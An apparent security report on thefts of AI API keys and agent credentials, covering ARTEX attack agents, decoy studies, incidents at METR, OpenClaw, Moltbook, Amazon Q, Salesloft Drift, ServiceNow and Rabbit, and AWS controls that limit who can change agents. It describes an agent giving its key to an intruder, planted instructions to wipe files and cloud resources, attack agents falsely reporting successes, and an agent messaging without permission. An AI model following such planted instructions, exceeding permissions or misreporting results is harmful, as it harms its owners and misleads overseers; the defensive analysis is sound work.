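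The thief also searched for Bedrock agents and knowledge bases. An administrator could have rewritten or deleted any agent in the account, but the victim had none. The search is weak evidence of the thief's intentions, because they also listed databases, servers, encryption keys and most other things in the account.

Brucato and Clark believe a language model helped the thief. One script referred to an Anthropic code repository that doesn't exist, and the thief tried to enter accounts with made-up numbers such as 123456789012.

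### Agents that search for keys

By the autumn of 2026, some attackers had handed most of this work to agents. Many of these attackers used ARTEX, a program for testing a network's defences. A developer called Autumn-27 had published it on GitHub in July. The operator sets a goal, a planning agent divides it into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary hacking tools.

Amazon learned how several of these campaigns worked from requests that the attackers' agents sent to its decoys. The requests, captured from October 3 to November 5, 2026, contained the agents' operating memory, CJ Moses reported on the AWS Security Blog. The decoys imitated services that run language models, according to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. An agent must send its model the information it needs to choose the next step, such as the goal and the results so far, so whoever runs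 the model server can read the attacker's plan. Zenity Labs (2026) had observed three operators in the same way between March and May, when the operators used its decoy servers to run hacking tools.

In the most prominent campaign, the agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, extracted their API keys and checked that the keys worked. They added working keys to a shared pool and used it to pay for the model calls needed to find more, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. ARTEX is well suited to this because, as the Japanese technology site @IT explains in *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」*, the program can switch keys automatically when one reaches its limit. The operators told their agents to work through a fixed list of countries, to prefer companies' live sites over personal projects, and to grade each credential by whether it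 worked and what it could reach.

The targets included "gateways", which are servers that pass an organisation's requests to several model providers and hold the keys for all of them. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* lists LiteLLM, One API, New API, Veloera and Sub2API. It also lists Dify, FastGPT, Langflow and RAGFlow, which companies use to build agents and other AI applications. The attacking agents got in through default passwords, unfinished installations, exposed settings files and known software flaws. They also searched GitHub, software packages and container images for keys.

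The agents' memory named hundreds of targets, but Amazon did not claim that the attackers had breached them all. It could not verify the results the agents reported on systems outside its own monitoring, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. The security company Check Point found that other ARTEX agents sometimes fail and report successes that never happened, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. The captured records are therefore better evidence of the operators' instructions than of the agents' results.

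The stolen keys may also have saved the operators less money than the idea of a self-financing campaign suggests. Check Point found ARTEX agents running large attacks for a few hundred dollars. Attackers mostly run ARTEX on DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because those models are cheap, according to an FBI alert reported in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. A key to a more expensive model might be worth more to a reseller than to the thief.

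In a case that Microsoft investigated, an agent began searching GitHub for secrets and five minutes later was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and encryption keys. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports the case without naming the victim. That speed matters to the owners of leaked keys, which often stay public for months. An agent was also thorough in a controlled test by GitGuardian, finding eight of nine planted secrets. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*, Google has documented a group of agents that automated both scanning for software flaws and harvesting credentials.

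The FBI said in its November 13, 2026 alert that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, hospitals, governments and other organisations, and that some had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Cybernews notes that the alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents, so it does not independently confirm those reports.

Attackers who went through ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, tried to sign in at more than 2,250 customer organisations. The security firm Huntress counted successful sign-ins at more than 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The Vanguard USA mistakenly gives the larger figure as the number of organisations the attackers gained access to.

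### Computing power, data and further credentials

Thieves can profit from a cloud account's model access, but they also use older methods such as mining cryptocurrency, which takes a great deal of computing power. In November 2025, Amazon detected thieves mining with stolen AWS credentials that had rights close to an administrator's. The miners were running within ten minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised IAM Credentials Power a Large AWS Crypto Mining Campaign* (2025). The thieves also turned on a setting that prevents the owner from deleting the rented machines until it is turned off. With credentials this powerful, they could probably have rewritten every agent in the account.

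Other thieves wanted data. Attackers who used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions took personal information on about 67,000 people, according to the FBI. In a case that the internet company Cloudflare investigated, attackers obtained an account-wide API token from a system that builds and releases software. They used it to request about 400 database copies in an hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that they received any.

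Thieves also use stolen credentials to get more credentials. The group behind the ConnectWise attack, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, guessed passwords more than 151,000 times in a separate operation without success. The stolen ConnectWise credentials belonged to applications, so they worked without anyone having to log in. In one customer's account, the intruders used the application's own access to give it the highest administrator role, and they added new secrets that would not expire until 2028. Cancelling the ConnectWise credentials would not have removed the new secrets.

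Thieves now look for coding agents' logins too. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that on October 21, 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the LiteLLM gateway that searched its users' machines for cloud credentials and for the files that keep developers logged in to Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. A thief with such a file might be able to use the developer's account with the model provider, but this would be theft of access and would not change the developer's own agent.

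### The missing case of a rewritten agent

None of these reports describes a thief using a stolen credential to change a victim's agent. The "hijacked" agents in TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* belong to a hacking tool derived from ARTEX, which the attackers ran on their own rented servers, although the headline can suggest that they took over a victim's agents.

The nearest case involves RAGFlow, one of the platforms on Amazon's list. Microsoft (2026) found that an intruder had altered RAGFlow's start-up code on a victim's server. Whenever someone entered a key for a new model provider, the altered program sent the intruder a copy and kept working normally. Because the victim's AI applications ran on this software, the intruder could perhaps have changed their answers too, but only collected keys. The intruder probably got in through a flaw in the exposed application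 rather than with a stolen credential.

An attack on an Azure environment comes closest to the deletion of an AI agent. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-3168 used the credentials of two service principals, Azure's equivalent of service accounts. The group used one to map the victim's resources for about 15 hours. It then used the other to make more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes, most of them successful, and to delete a key vault and a function app, which holds cloud functions. Locks and deletion protection blocked some of the other attempts. The secret for one of the service principals had appeared in a public GitHub discussion and stayed visible in the edit history after someone removed it from the message, according to Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure*. Microsoft could not tell whether the group had found it there.

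Storm-3168 illustrates the danger to agents better than Storm-0501, the group that took over a company's whole cloud, because Storm-3168 needed only the roles that the victim had assigned to a program. If the refund function had been in that function app, the agent would have stopped issuing refunds. However, no agent has been reported among the losses.

Thieves may leave agents alone because changing them brings little profit. Stolen model access is worth about the same whoever the victim is, and a marketplace will resell it. To make money from the refund agent, a thief would have to learn how the shop handles refunds, arrange a way to receive the money, and finish before the shop or the payment company noticed. Someone who could edit the agent might find it easier to steal the payment company's key. This explanation fits most of what thieves have done, but it may not hold for long. ARTEX's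 operators already have their agents grade credentials by what they give access to, and an agent can read another agent's instructions much more cheaply than a person can.

There may also have been few agents worth targeting. The thief in Sysdig's case looked for agents and found none, but that is only one case. Nobody has published how many of the accounts that thieves enter contain an agent that can move money or read valuable data.

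AWS records rewritten instructions by default, so poor logging is less likely to hide them than other kinds of tampering. Under the default settings, a thief could have planted a false memory in an AgentCore agent, or overridden an Anthropic agent's instructions for a single session, without the owner noticing. An edit to a function's code appears in the logs but looks like any other release.

A larger limitation of the decoys is that none offered thieves an agent to rewrite. Amazon's and Zenity's decoys imitated model services, while Permiso and hrbrmstr left AWS keys exposed as bait, and all of these attract people who want to run models. Pillar's decoys came closer, because some imitated MCP tool servers. By the end of January 2026, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign that was looking for such servers. Pillar interpreted this as preparation for moving deeper into companies'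 networks, so at least one group was already interested in what agents can reach. A security team could test whether thieves would rewrite an agent by exposing a key to an account that contains a convincing decoy agent, with a refund tool that pays out nothing.

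## Incidents in which agents or their keys were taken

The thieves in the decoy studies mostly wanted to run models. Incidents involving real companies and users show a wider range of harm, including one case in which an attacker rewrote an agent's instructions. In several of the best-known cases, though, researchers showed what a thief could have done, and there is no sign that one did.

### A model key that an agent gave away

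METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do, has published the fullest account of a theft. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from AWS. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the internet, behind a Google login. It held an API key for METR's account with a model provider.

The researcher had used an AI model to write most of the application's code. The login check "failed open", meaning that when it broke, the application let everyone in. The application gave no warning, and the server stayed open to the public for several days. METR suspects that the intruder found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested language models or agents.

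The intruder then asked an agent for its API key, and the agent supplied it. The intruder didn't need prompt injection, because the open login let them talk to the agent as its owner would. They also added their own login key to the server, so fixing the web application's login would not have shut them out.

Over the next three weeks, the intruder used the stolen key to run up about $600,000 in model usage. That is roughly $29,000 a day, more than half the worst-case daily cost to a victim that Sysdig calculated in 2024.

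METR's normal work helped hide the theft. Its evaluations use very large numbers of tokens, and its staff were used to odd rate-limit errors, many of them unrelated to heavy use. The internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding a limit. The provider had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived and no budget ran out. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

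A customer who pays for usage is more likely to notice a stolen key. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* describes a small team whose costs jumped from $180 a month to $82,000 in 48 hours, which one of the developers called "obvious abuse". The thief in the METR incident spent less per day and went undetected for much longer.

METR eventually recognised that the extra traffic didn't belong to any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. It revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the server, replaced every credential on it, and wiped the researcher's laptop. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found that the intruder had taken only the one key.

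The intruder could probably have done more, since someone who can log in to the server where agents run may be able to delete the agents or change their instructions. METR does not report that the intruder did either. The stolen key worked only for models that anyone can pay to use. METR has other keys that give access to unreleased models, or to models without their usual safeguards, but this researcher did not have those keys.

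Other attackers may have wanted those keys. In May 2026, a group that seemed to want money, and perhaps access to the most advanced models, used agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to phish its staff. METR learned of the campaign from a tip and switched off nearly all its public services while it investigated. It found no sign that the group had obtained anything non-public.

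### Agents and tokens left in the open

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source personal agent that people install on their own computer or a rented server. The owner controls it through chat messages or a web panel, and can connect it to email, calendars and many other services. The panel displays a settings file with the credentials for those services in plain text. Anyone who can open the panel without logging in can therefore manage the agent and copy those credentials without stealing a key first.

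In January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of these panels on the public internet, according to MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods. The researcher read other people's credentials from the settings files. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces MITRE's record of the case, lists Anthropic API keys, Telegram and Slack credentials, and links for adding a device to someone's Signal account. The researcher also asked an agent to use its skills through its chat box, and gained full control of the container it was running in. MITRE classes the case as an exercise, not an attack.

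Counts of exposed panels soon grew much larger. The security company Censys had identified more than 21,000 by January 31, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted over 30,000 for the security-ratings company Bitsight between January 27 and February 8. *ASTELD* (2026) puts the count at about 500,000 by late March and says attackers could take over more than 15,000 of those panels through known software flaws.

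Most of these numbers count panels that a stranger could reach, whether or not the stranger could use them. Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* points out that scanners can recognise a panel even when it asks for a password. According to the blog HackingPassion, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found over 1,800 panels within seconds but only eight that were completely open. It is unclear how many of the 1,800 he checked, so these figures can't be used to estimate what share of panels were open.

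Cruz explains how a panel ends up open. OpenClaw requires a password or token for connections from other machines, but it accepts a single letter as a password, and versions before the final name change could run with no password. Some owners also install a relay program on the same machine so that they can reach the panel from anywhere. Every visitor then appears to be connecting from that machine, so OpenClaw may not require a password or token.

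Attackers look for these panels. Cruz quotes the operator of a decoy OpenClaw server, who saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection, while the more skilled ones ignored the model and tried to get past the login and run commands directly. This decoy resembled an agent more closely than the decoys that imitated model services did. The operator describes attempts to take control of it but no attempt to rewrite its instructions.

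Weak access control is also the most common problem reported with OpenClaw. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified the weaknesses in a set of security reports and put 35.3% of them in this group. The group includes agents that exceed their permissions, so not all of these cases involve an outsider. One user complained that the agent had begun sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

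No company could close all the open panels at once because each owner runs a separate copy of the software. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, a single mistake exposed everyone, but the site's operator could fix it centrally.

The code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a database key. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that Supabase, the company hosting the database, designs such keys to be public. They are safe if the customer sets rules about which records each visitor may see. Moltbook, whose founder had said that AI wrote all the site's code, had not set these rules. Anyone with the key could read and change the whole database, including 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in to the site, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages. Some of the messages contained OpenAI API keys.

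Wiz read some of these records, including the tokens of well-known agents, and edited one post to prove it could. It does not report logging in as anyone's agent. Wiz told Moltbook about the problem late on January 31, 2026, and the site protected the most sensitive tables about an hour and a half later. Wiz then found that it could still edit posts and that more tables were open. Moltbook secured the last of these tables about three hours after the first report. O'Reilly had found the same flaw independently, and it is not known whether anyone malicious had found it too.

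Wiz concludes that anyone could have hijacked any account on Moltbook. A stranger with an agent's token could have posted and sent messages under its name. Okta's *Agents run amok* suggests that a thief might have used a popular agent to promote a cryptocurrency fraud. But the agents ran elsewhere, and a Moltbook token gave no access to their instructions, memory or other tools. The token was a tool credential, like the payment company's key in the refund example, but far less valuable.

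Permission to edit posts was perhaps the greater danger, because an attacker could have put malicious instructions into a post that thousands of agents would read. Whether the agents followed them would have depended on their models and on what their owners let them do. Far fewer people were at risk than the number of tokens suggests, because the site let anyone register as many agents as they liked. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

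### Destructive instructions in Amazon's coding agent

In July 2025, an attacker changed the instructions of Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding agent. Many programmers use it through an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. AWS keeps the extension's code in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change.

The attacker got in through the system that builds the extension. When someone proposed a change, AWS's CodeBuild service automatically built the software with that change, which meant running a stranger's code. AWS (2025) found that the attacker had used such a build to extract a GitHub token from the build machine's memory. The token had more permissions than it needed. The attacker could use it to add code to the repository, and the release system included that code in the next version, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual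 Studio Code* (2025).

AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the planted text contained instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources, including storage buckets, servers and IAM users. The attacker had no access to any customer's AWS account, so the agent would have had to use the access each programmer had already given it. A token for one repository could therefore have led to deletions in many companies' accounts.

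The attack failed because the attacker made a mistake in the code. AWS states that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, while Wiz's *CodeBreach* states that the code did run on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Because of the mistake, nobody learned whether the model would have followed the instruction.

The malicious version stayed available for about six days. The attacker's code entered the repository on July 13, AWS released it as version 1.84.0 on July 17, and AWS learned of it on July 23, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. AWS credits security researchers with reporting the problem. The attacker also contacted the news site 404 Media, wanting to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater", according to BeyondMachines. AWS revoked the token, removed the code, withdrew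 the malicious version and released a clean version.

This attacker apparently wanted publicity instead of money, and someone with that motive may rewrite an agent's instructions even if doing so brings little profit.

The case also shows a risk of keeping the recovery copy of an agent's definition in a code repository. If the shop's release system automatically deploys whatever is in the repository, a thief with a repository token could remove the 30-day rule without any permissions in the shop's AWS account.

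### A chat agent's tokens at Salesloft

A month later, thieves used the credentials of a chat agent called Drift without tampering with the agent itself. Companies put Drift, which is owned by the sales software maker Salesloft, on their websites to talk to potential buyers. They had typically connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

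The thieves had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, according to The Record. They later got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens there. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the thieves got into the GitHub account.

From August 8 to at least August 18, the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a warning from Google's security researchers, concludes that the thieves were mainly looking for more credentials. They searched the copied data for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake. The data included support cases, where people sometimes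 paste such secrets. A token from a sales chat agent could therefore have led to a key that controls an unrelated agent in a customer's AWS account, though the researchers don't report that it did.

On August 9, the thieves also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They deleted the jobs they had used to query Salesforce, but the logs remained, so customers could still search them for evidence of what the thieves had taken.

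Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). At least 22 companies had confirmed that they were, according to SQ Magazine. The larger number could include companies whose tokens were stolen but never used.

Larsen and colleagues don't say who first noticed the thefts. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Google cut Drift off from Workspace soon afterwards. Salesforce later restored its connection to Salesloft's other products, but SQ Magazine reports that Drift stayed offline. The thieves had only copied data, but to stop them the companies had to shut off the agent, even for customers whose tokens the thieves hadn't used.

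### One secret for every ServiceNow customer

ServiceNow sells a platform that large companies use to handle requests for things such as technical support and new equipment. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that ServiceNow's AI agents accepted a secret that was the same for every customer. The flaw is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-12420.

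The secret was meant to let outside programs pass messages to a company's agents. Anyone who learned it could send messages to any customer with the feature active. ServiceNow then identified the sender by email address, without requiring a password or second factor. A stranger who knew an administrator's address could therefore act as that administrator in the conversation.

Costello thinks this would have been a fairly small problem without the agents. An impostor could have sent the support staff a misleading message, but could not have read the replies. However, ServiceNow had given every customer of its AI product an example agent that could create any kind of record, including user accounts. Costello found a way to start this agent through the chat interface, even if the customer had never made it available there.

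In a test, Costello posed as an administrator and had the agent create a new user with full administrator rights. The agent was supposed to act only under supervision, and it asked for confirmation before each step. But it asked the person who had given the order, and Costello confirmed. An attacker could have used the new account to change or delete the customer's other agents.

This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the order ServiceNow's agent received appeared to come from someone fully entitled to give it, so a more careful model would not have helped much. Costello recommends requiring a second authentication factor before the platform links a sender to an account.

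AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the secret and removing the example agent. Customers who run the software on their own servers had to install an update. The details became public in January 2026. According to Red Hot Cyber, ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks on customers through the flaw. MITRE's official record, *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform*, also lists its exploitation as "none". AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, a judgement about what an attacker could have done.

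### The Rabbit R1 in 2024

An earlier case involved the Rabbit R1, a pocket device with a voice-controlled AI assistant. On May 16, 2024, a group called Rabbitude gained access to the code behind the device and found API keys written into it. One belonged to Rabbit's account with ElevenLabs, whose software turned the assistant's written answers into speech.

Rabbitude said that this key alone would have let it read every answer that any R1 had given, change what the devices said, and disable all the devices. The group could have changed the answers by having ElevenLabs replace certain words, but this would not have changed the assistant's instructions. Deleting the assistant's voices would have crashed Rabbit's system, so a credential for a single tool could have stopped every copy of the agent.

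The group did not carry out either threat. To prove its access, it sent 404 Media emails from addresses that Rabbit used internally. It published its findings on June 25 and said that Rabbit had known about the leak and ignored it. Rabbit (2024) said instead that it learned of the problem that day and replaced the keys, which briefly took the devices offline. Rabbit found no sign that anyone had stolen customers' data. It later wrote in its *penetration test results and security measures to protect data security* that an employee, whom it had since dismissed, had leaked the keys.

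### What was done and what was only possible

In the table, "done" means someone did it to a system in real use. "Possible" means researchers showed it in a test or the access would probably have allowed it.

| Case | Agent used | Instructions changed | Tools reached | Agent disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Done, to get the model key | Possible | Possible | Done by METR, which stopped the server |
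| OpenClaw panels | Done, by a researcher | Possible | Done, by a researcher | Possible |
| Moltbook | No, but a stranger could have posted in its name | Possible only through planted posts | Possible, for the agents' Moltbook accounts | Possible, on Moltbook only |
| Amazon Q | Possible (the attempt failed) | Done | Possible (the attempt failed) | Possible |
| Salesloft Drift | Unknown | Unknown | Done | Done by Salesloft and its partners, which revoked the tokens |
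| ServiceNow | Possible (shown in a test) | Possible | Possible (shown in a test) | Possible |
| Rabbit R1 | No | No, but the spoken answers could have been altered | Done, by the finders | Possible; done briefly by Rabbit, which replaced the keys |

Whenever an agent stopped working, its owner or a partner company had stopped it in response to the incident. Amazon Q is the only case in which an attacker is known to have changed an agent's instructions. The intruders got in through a broken login, an open panel, a public database key, a build system, a code repository or a shared secret. In the seven incidents, no intruder started with a stolen credential that had permission to update a hosted agent.

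These cases are weak evidence of how often each outcome occurs. Several are public because the finder or attacker wanted them to be. Wiz and AppOmni sell security products and gain attention from a striking discovery, Rabbitude was campaigning against Rabbit, and the Amazon Q attacker went to the press. Researchers also normally stop before doing damage, so their cases account for many of the "possible" entries in the table. Including the ARTEX campaigns, many of whose victims remain unnamed, would add key thefts but few details about the agents that relied on those keys.

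Companies can report only the thefts they notice. METR, which studies AI agents, took three weeks to notice $600,000 worth of stolen use. A thief who changed one line of the refund agent's instructions and took a few hundred dollars a week might never appear in any statistics. Thefts involving large platforms are also more likely to become public than those at small businesses. Salesloft had to warn hundreds of customers, whereas a shop that lost money through its own agent could fix the agent and tell no one.

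Companies may also understate an incident at first. AWS's original bulletin on Amazon Q said that someone had "attempted" a code change and that no end users had been affected. Two days later, AWS revised the bulletin to acknowledge that it had distributed the malicious code to users. McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* criticised the company's slowness. METR volunteered much more, including its own mistakes, but only about five months after the theft. Some thefts from 2026 are therefore probably not yet public.

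## Limiting who can change or delete an agent

A thief can rewrite or delete a hosted agent only with a management permission over the agent or something it depends on. The owner can't prevent every leak, but can limit how many credentials carry such permissions and how much each one allows.

### Separate roles for the refund agent

The shop's staff and programs need to call, edit, publish, stop and delete the refund agent. On AWS, a short policy can give each task to a separate role.

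| Role | Who takes it on | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The shop's web server | Call the refund agent through the alias "live" |
| Editor | Developers | Change the draft, prepare it and test it |
| Publisher | The release system | Make a version, point "live" to it and update the refund function |
| Emergency | Staff on call | Stop the agent or its refunds, and restart them |
| Deletion | Two managers, with a second login factor | Delete the agent, its versions, its memory or the refund function |

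The policy also bars anyone outside the deletion role from deleting any of these things. It bars the website role from doing anything except calling the agent, whatever permissions someone gives that role later.

The website's permission covers only the alias "live" because the draft has an alias too. If the permission covered every alias, a thief with the website's credential could also send messages to an unfinished draft whose limits nobody had tested.

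Someone who steals a developer's credential can alter the draft, but customers keep getting version 7. However, Bedrock makes each new version by copying the draft, so a thief could add a line to the draft and wait for the release system to publish it along with a legitimate change. The release system should overwrite the draft with an approved copy just before it makes the version.

In a small team, the same two people may edit, publish and delete agents. Separate roles still help if each person takes on a role only when they need it. A key stolen from a developer's laptop would then usually carry only the editor's permissions.

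The shop can't reproduce this arrangement on Anthropic's service with an ordinary workspace key, because that key can both call and rewrite an agent. It can at least put the refund agent in its own workspace, so that the key can't be used on other agents. Google Cloud's ordinary user role also allows both, but a customer can build a custom role from selected permissions.

### How AWS evaluates a request

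Suppose a thief steals the website's credential and asks AWS to change the refund agent's instructions. AWS uses the signature to identify the role behind the request, then checks the policies that apply to it. AWS refuses the request if any policy contains a matching "deny", or if none contains a matching "allow". The website role's only "allow" covers calling the agent through "live", so the edit would fail even without the prohibition.

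The prohibition matters if a developer later makes a mistake, such as giving the website role every Bedrock permission to get rid of an error message. The thief's request would then match an "allow", but AWS would still refuse it because a single "deny" overrides any number of "allows".

The same developer might also remove the "deny". It would be easy to find, because AWS's error messages include the type of policy that blocked the request, as those in Sonrai Security's *Cracks in the Bedrock* show. A prohibition that has to hold needs to be somewhere the developer can't edit it.

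### The function's code and the agent identity

A policy that covered only Bedrock would not protect the refund function, because Lambda has its own permissions. The shop therefore needs to let only the publisher role change the function's code and settings, since the settings determine which shared code the function loads.

The agent's role needs protection from three kinds of change. Someone who can edit the role's permissions can expand or remove the agent's access. Someone who can edit the list of who may take on the role can add themselves and use its permissions without going through the agent. An editor who can pass any role to Bedrock can replace the agent's role with a more powerful one, so the editor should be able to pass only the role made for the refund agent.

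Anyone who can freely edit IAM policies can give themselves every permission in the table. An IAM admin credential is therefore as dangerous as one that holds both the deletion and publisher roles, and the shop should guard it accordingly.

The shop should write a role specifically for this agent. The role needs to let the agent run one model, call the refund function, use its own memory and write logs. The tests on Google Cloud and AWS showed how far a captured agent could reach under a provider's default identity. Unit 42 considers a custom role the most effective way to limit that reach on AWS, and Google suggested the equivalent, a custom service account, for Vertex AI. A custom identity stops a captured agent from reaching other agents, but it is no safer than the default if the developer copies the default's permissions into it. It also doesn't stop a thief with a developer's key from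 rewriting the agent.

For Google Cloud, Unit 42 also advises companies to review a new agent as carefully as any other production code. They should check its permissions and the source of its code, test it in a controlled setting, and narrow its OAuth scopes. Narrowing the scopes is hard because Unit 42 found that customers couldn't edit the defaults.

A company can also lose track of which agents it has. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies in other countries, recommends a registry that ties each agent's identity to its authorised roles. The owner regularly compares the registry with the agents that are running and denies access to any unregistered agent or key. At the shop, this could reveal an extra agent that a thief had created under an existing role.

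### Reviewed releases and pinned versions

The shop can also bar everyone from editing the production agent by hand. It would keep the agent's definition and the function's code in a repository, where one developer proposes a change and another approves it. The release system would apply approved changes, using the only credential that can edit and publish the agent. A thief with a developer's AWS key could no longer rewrite the agent, and a thief with a developer's repository login would still need a second person's approval.

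This makes the release system a more valuable target. In the Amazon Q case, a review rule would have helped only if the repository had enforced it for the stolen token too. The shop should also run test builds of proposed changes without any credential that can alter the repository or the agent, because these builds may run code that nobody has approved yet.

Review covers only changes that pass through the repository. If the refund agent loads a skill from a storage bucket or uses a shared prompt template, anyone who can write to either can change the agent without a review. Only the release system should have write access to the bucket and the template as well.

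Pinning limits the effect of an edit that gets through. The alias "live" already pins the agent's definition, and the shop can also make version 7 call a fixed version of the refund function. New function code uploaded by a thief then doesn't affect customers unless the thief also changes which version the agent calls. On AgentCore, the shop would have to create an address tied to one version instead of using the default. A pin is useful only if the people and programs that can edit the agent can't change the pin, so the table lists permission to change the alias under the publisher, not the editor.

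The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend using cryptographic integrity checks on an agent's task definition and comparing its current objectives with an approved baseline. The shop could do both with a small program that has only read permissions. At each release, the program would record a fingerprint (a short value that changes if the text does) of the approved definition. Every few minutes, it would compare that with the fingerprint of the definition in use. Lambda provides a fingerprint of each function's code, so the program could check the refund function in the same way.

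Such a check doesn't depend on who made the change, so it would catch an edit that a thief made with the release system's own credential, even though that edit looks legitimate in the logs. It would miss a change that the thief had put through the repository, because the altered definition would then be the approved one.

### Separate accounts for development and production

An AWS credential can't be used to do anything in another account unless that account grants it access. The shop could therefore keep the real refund agent in a production account and let developers experiment in a second one, with invented orders and a test key from the payment company. If a developer then published a key from the second account on GitHub, a thief could rewrite or delete only the test agent, which can't pay anyone.

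Separate accounts also limit the damage that overly broad permissions can cause. In a development account, the role from AWS's starter toolkit would expose only test agents. A separate Google Cloud project limits the default service agent in the same way.

Keeping production in a separate account gives little protection if every developer's login can take on an administrator role there, because a thief who steals any one of those logins can do the same. The release system needs this kind of cross-account access, but most developers don't.

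A team using the older Bedrock agent service may be unable to split development and production into separate accounts, because AWS no longer lets new accounts create agents on that service. It would have to move to AgentCore or keep both in one account.

### Denies that an account's administrator cannot lift

An administrator of the production account, or a thief with the administrator's credential, could undo every rule described so far. Storm-0501 removed many of its victim's locks on Azure this way.

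AWS lets a company group its accounts into an organisation and use service control policies (SCPs), set from a separate management account, to limit what users and roles in those accounts can do. An SCP grants no permissions. A "deny" in an SCP applies to every user and role in the accounts it covers, including their administrators, and only someone with authority over the organisation can remove it.

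For the refund agent, an SCP could stop everyone except the deletion role from deleting the agent, its versions or its function. The SCP should also deny changes to that role, because an administrator in the production account could otherwise add themselves to the list of people who may take it on, and then delete the agent.

The SCP should also stop the account from leaving the organisation, because the SCP would no longer apply if it left. SCPs don't restrict the management account, so the shop shouldn't run agents there. With these precautions, a thief who controlled the whole production account couldn't remove the agent's definition or its earlier versions, but could still cause an outage in other ways, such as by breaking the agent's connection to the order database.

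All this depends on AWS enforcing SCPs for every credential, which it failed to do for about seven weeks. In January 2026, Sonrai Security, whose access-control product relies partly on SCPs, tested bedrock-mantle, a recently launched Bedrock endpoint (an address to which programs send requests). A Sonrai researcher wrote an SCP that denied every permission on the endpoint, then tried to run a model there with three kinds of credential. After one request succeeded, the researcher put the same "deny" in a policy attached directly to the user.

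| Credential | "Deny" in the user's own policy | "Deny" in an SCP |
|---|---|---|
| Request signed with ordinary AWS credentials | Refused | Refused |
| Short-term Bedrock API key | Refused | Refused |
| Long-term Bedrock API key | Refused | Allowed |

The long-term key got past the SCP for all seven permissions that Sonrai tested. One of these was the permission to use a bearer token on the endpoint at all, so an SCP meant to ban long-term keys there wouldn't have stopped them. On Bedrock's older endpoint, the SCP blocked both kinds of API key, so a company that had tested its rules only there would have had good reason to think they worked.

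Sonrai reported the problem to AWS on January 20. AWS said the problem lasted from December 4, 2025 to January 26, 2026 and affected no customers that it could identify. According to Sonrai's timeline, AWS began full enforcement on January 29, three days after the end date AWS gave. Sonrai confirmed on February 5 that the bypass no longer worked.

The gap put no agent definitions at risk, because the affected permissions were for running models and a Bedrock API key can't edit an agent. Someone inside a company, or a thief with a long-term key, could have used the gap to run a model that the company had forbidden. Sonrai calls the scope "relatively minor". The finding matters for agents because the SCP was written correctly and worked for two of the three credential types, so reading the policy would not have revealed that it failed for the third.

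The shop should therefore test its prohibitions with each type of credential it uses. In a test account under the same SCP, it could try to edit, publish and delete a copy of the refund agent, using in turn a developer's access key, a temporary role credential and both kinds of Bedrock key. Each credential must otherwise have permission to take these actions, because without a matching "allow" AWS would refuse the request even if the SCP didn't work. The tester should also read the error message to see why AWS refused.

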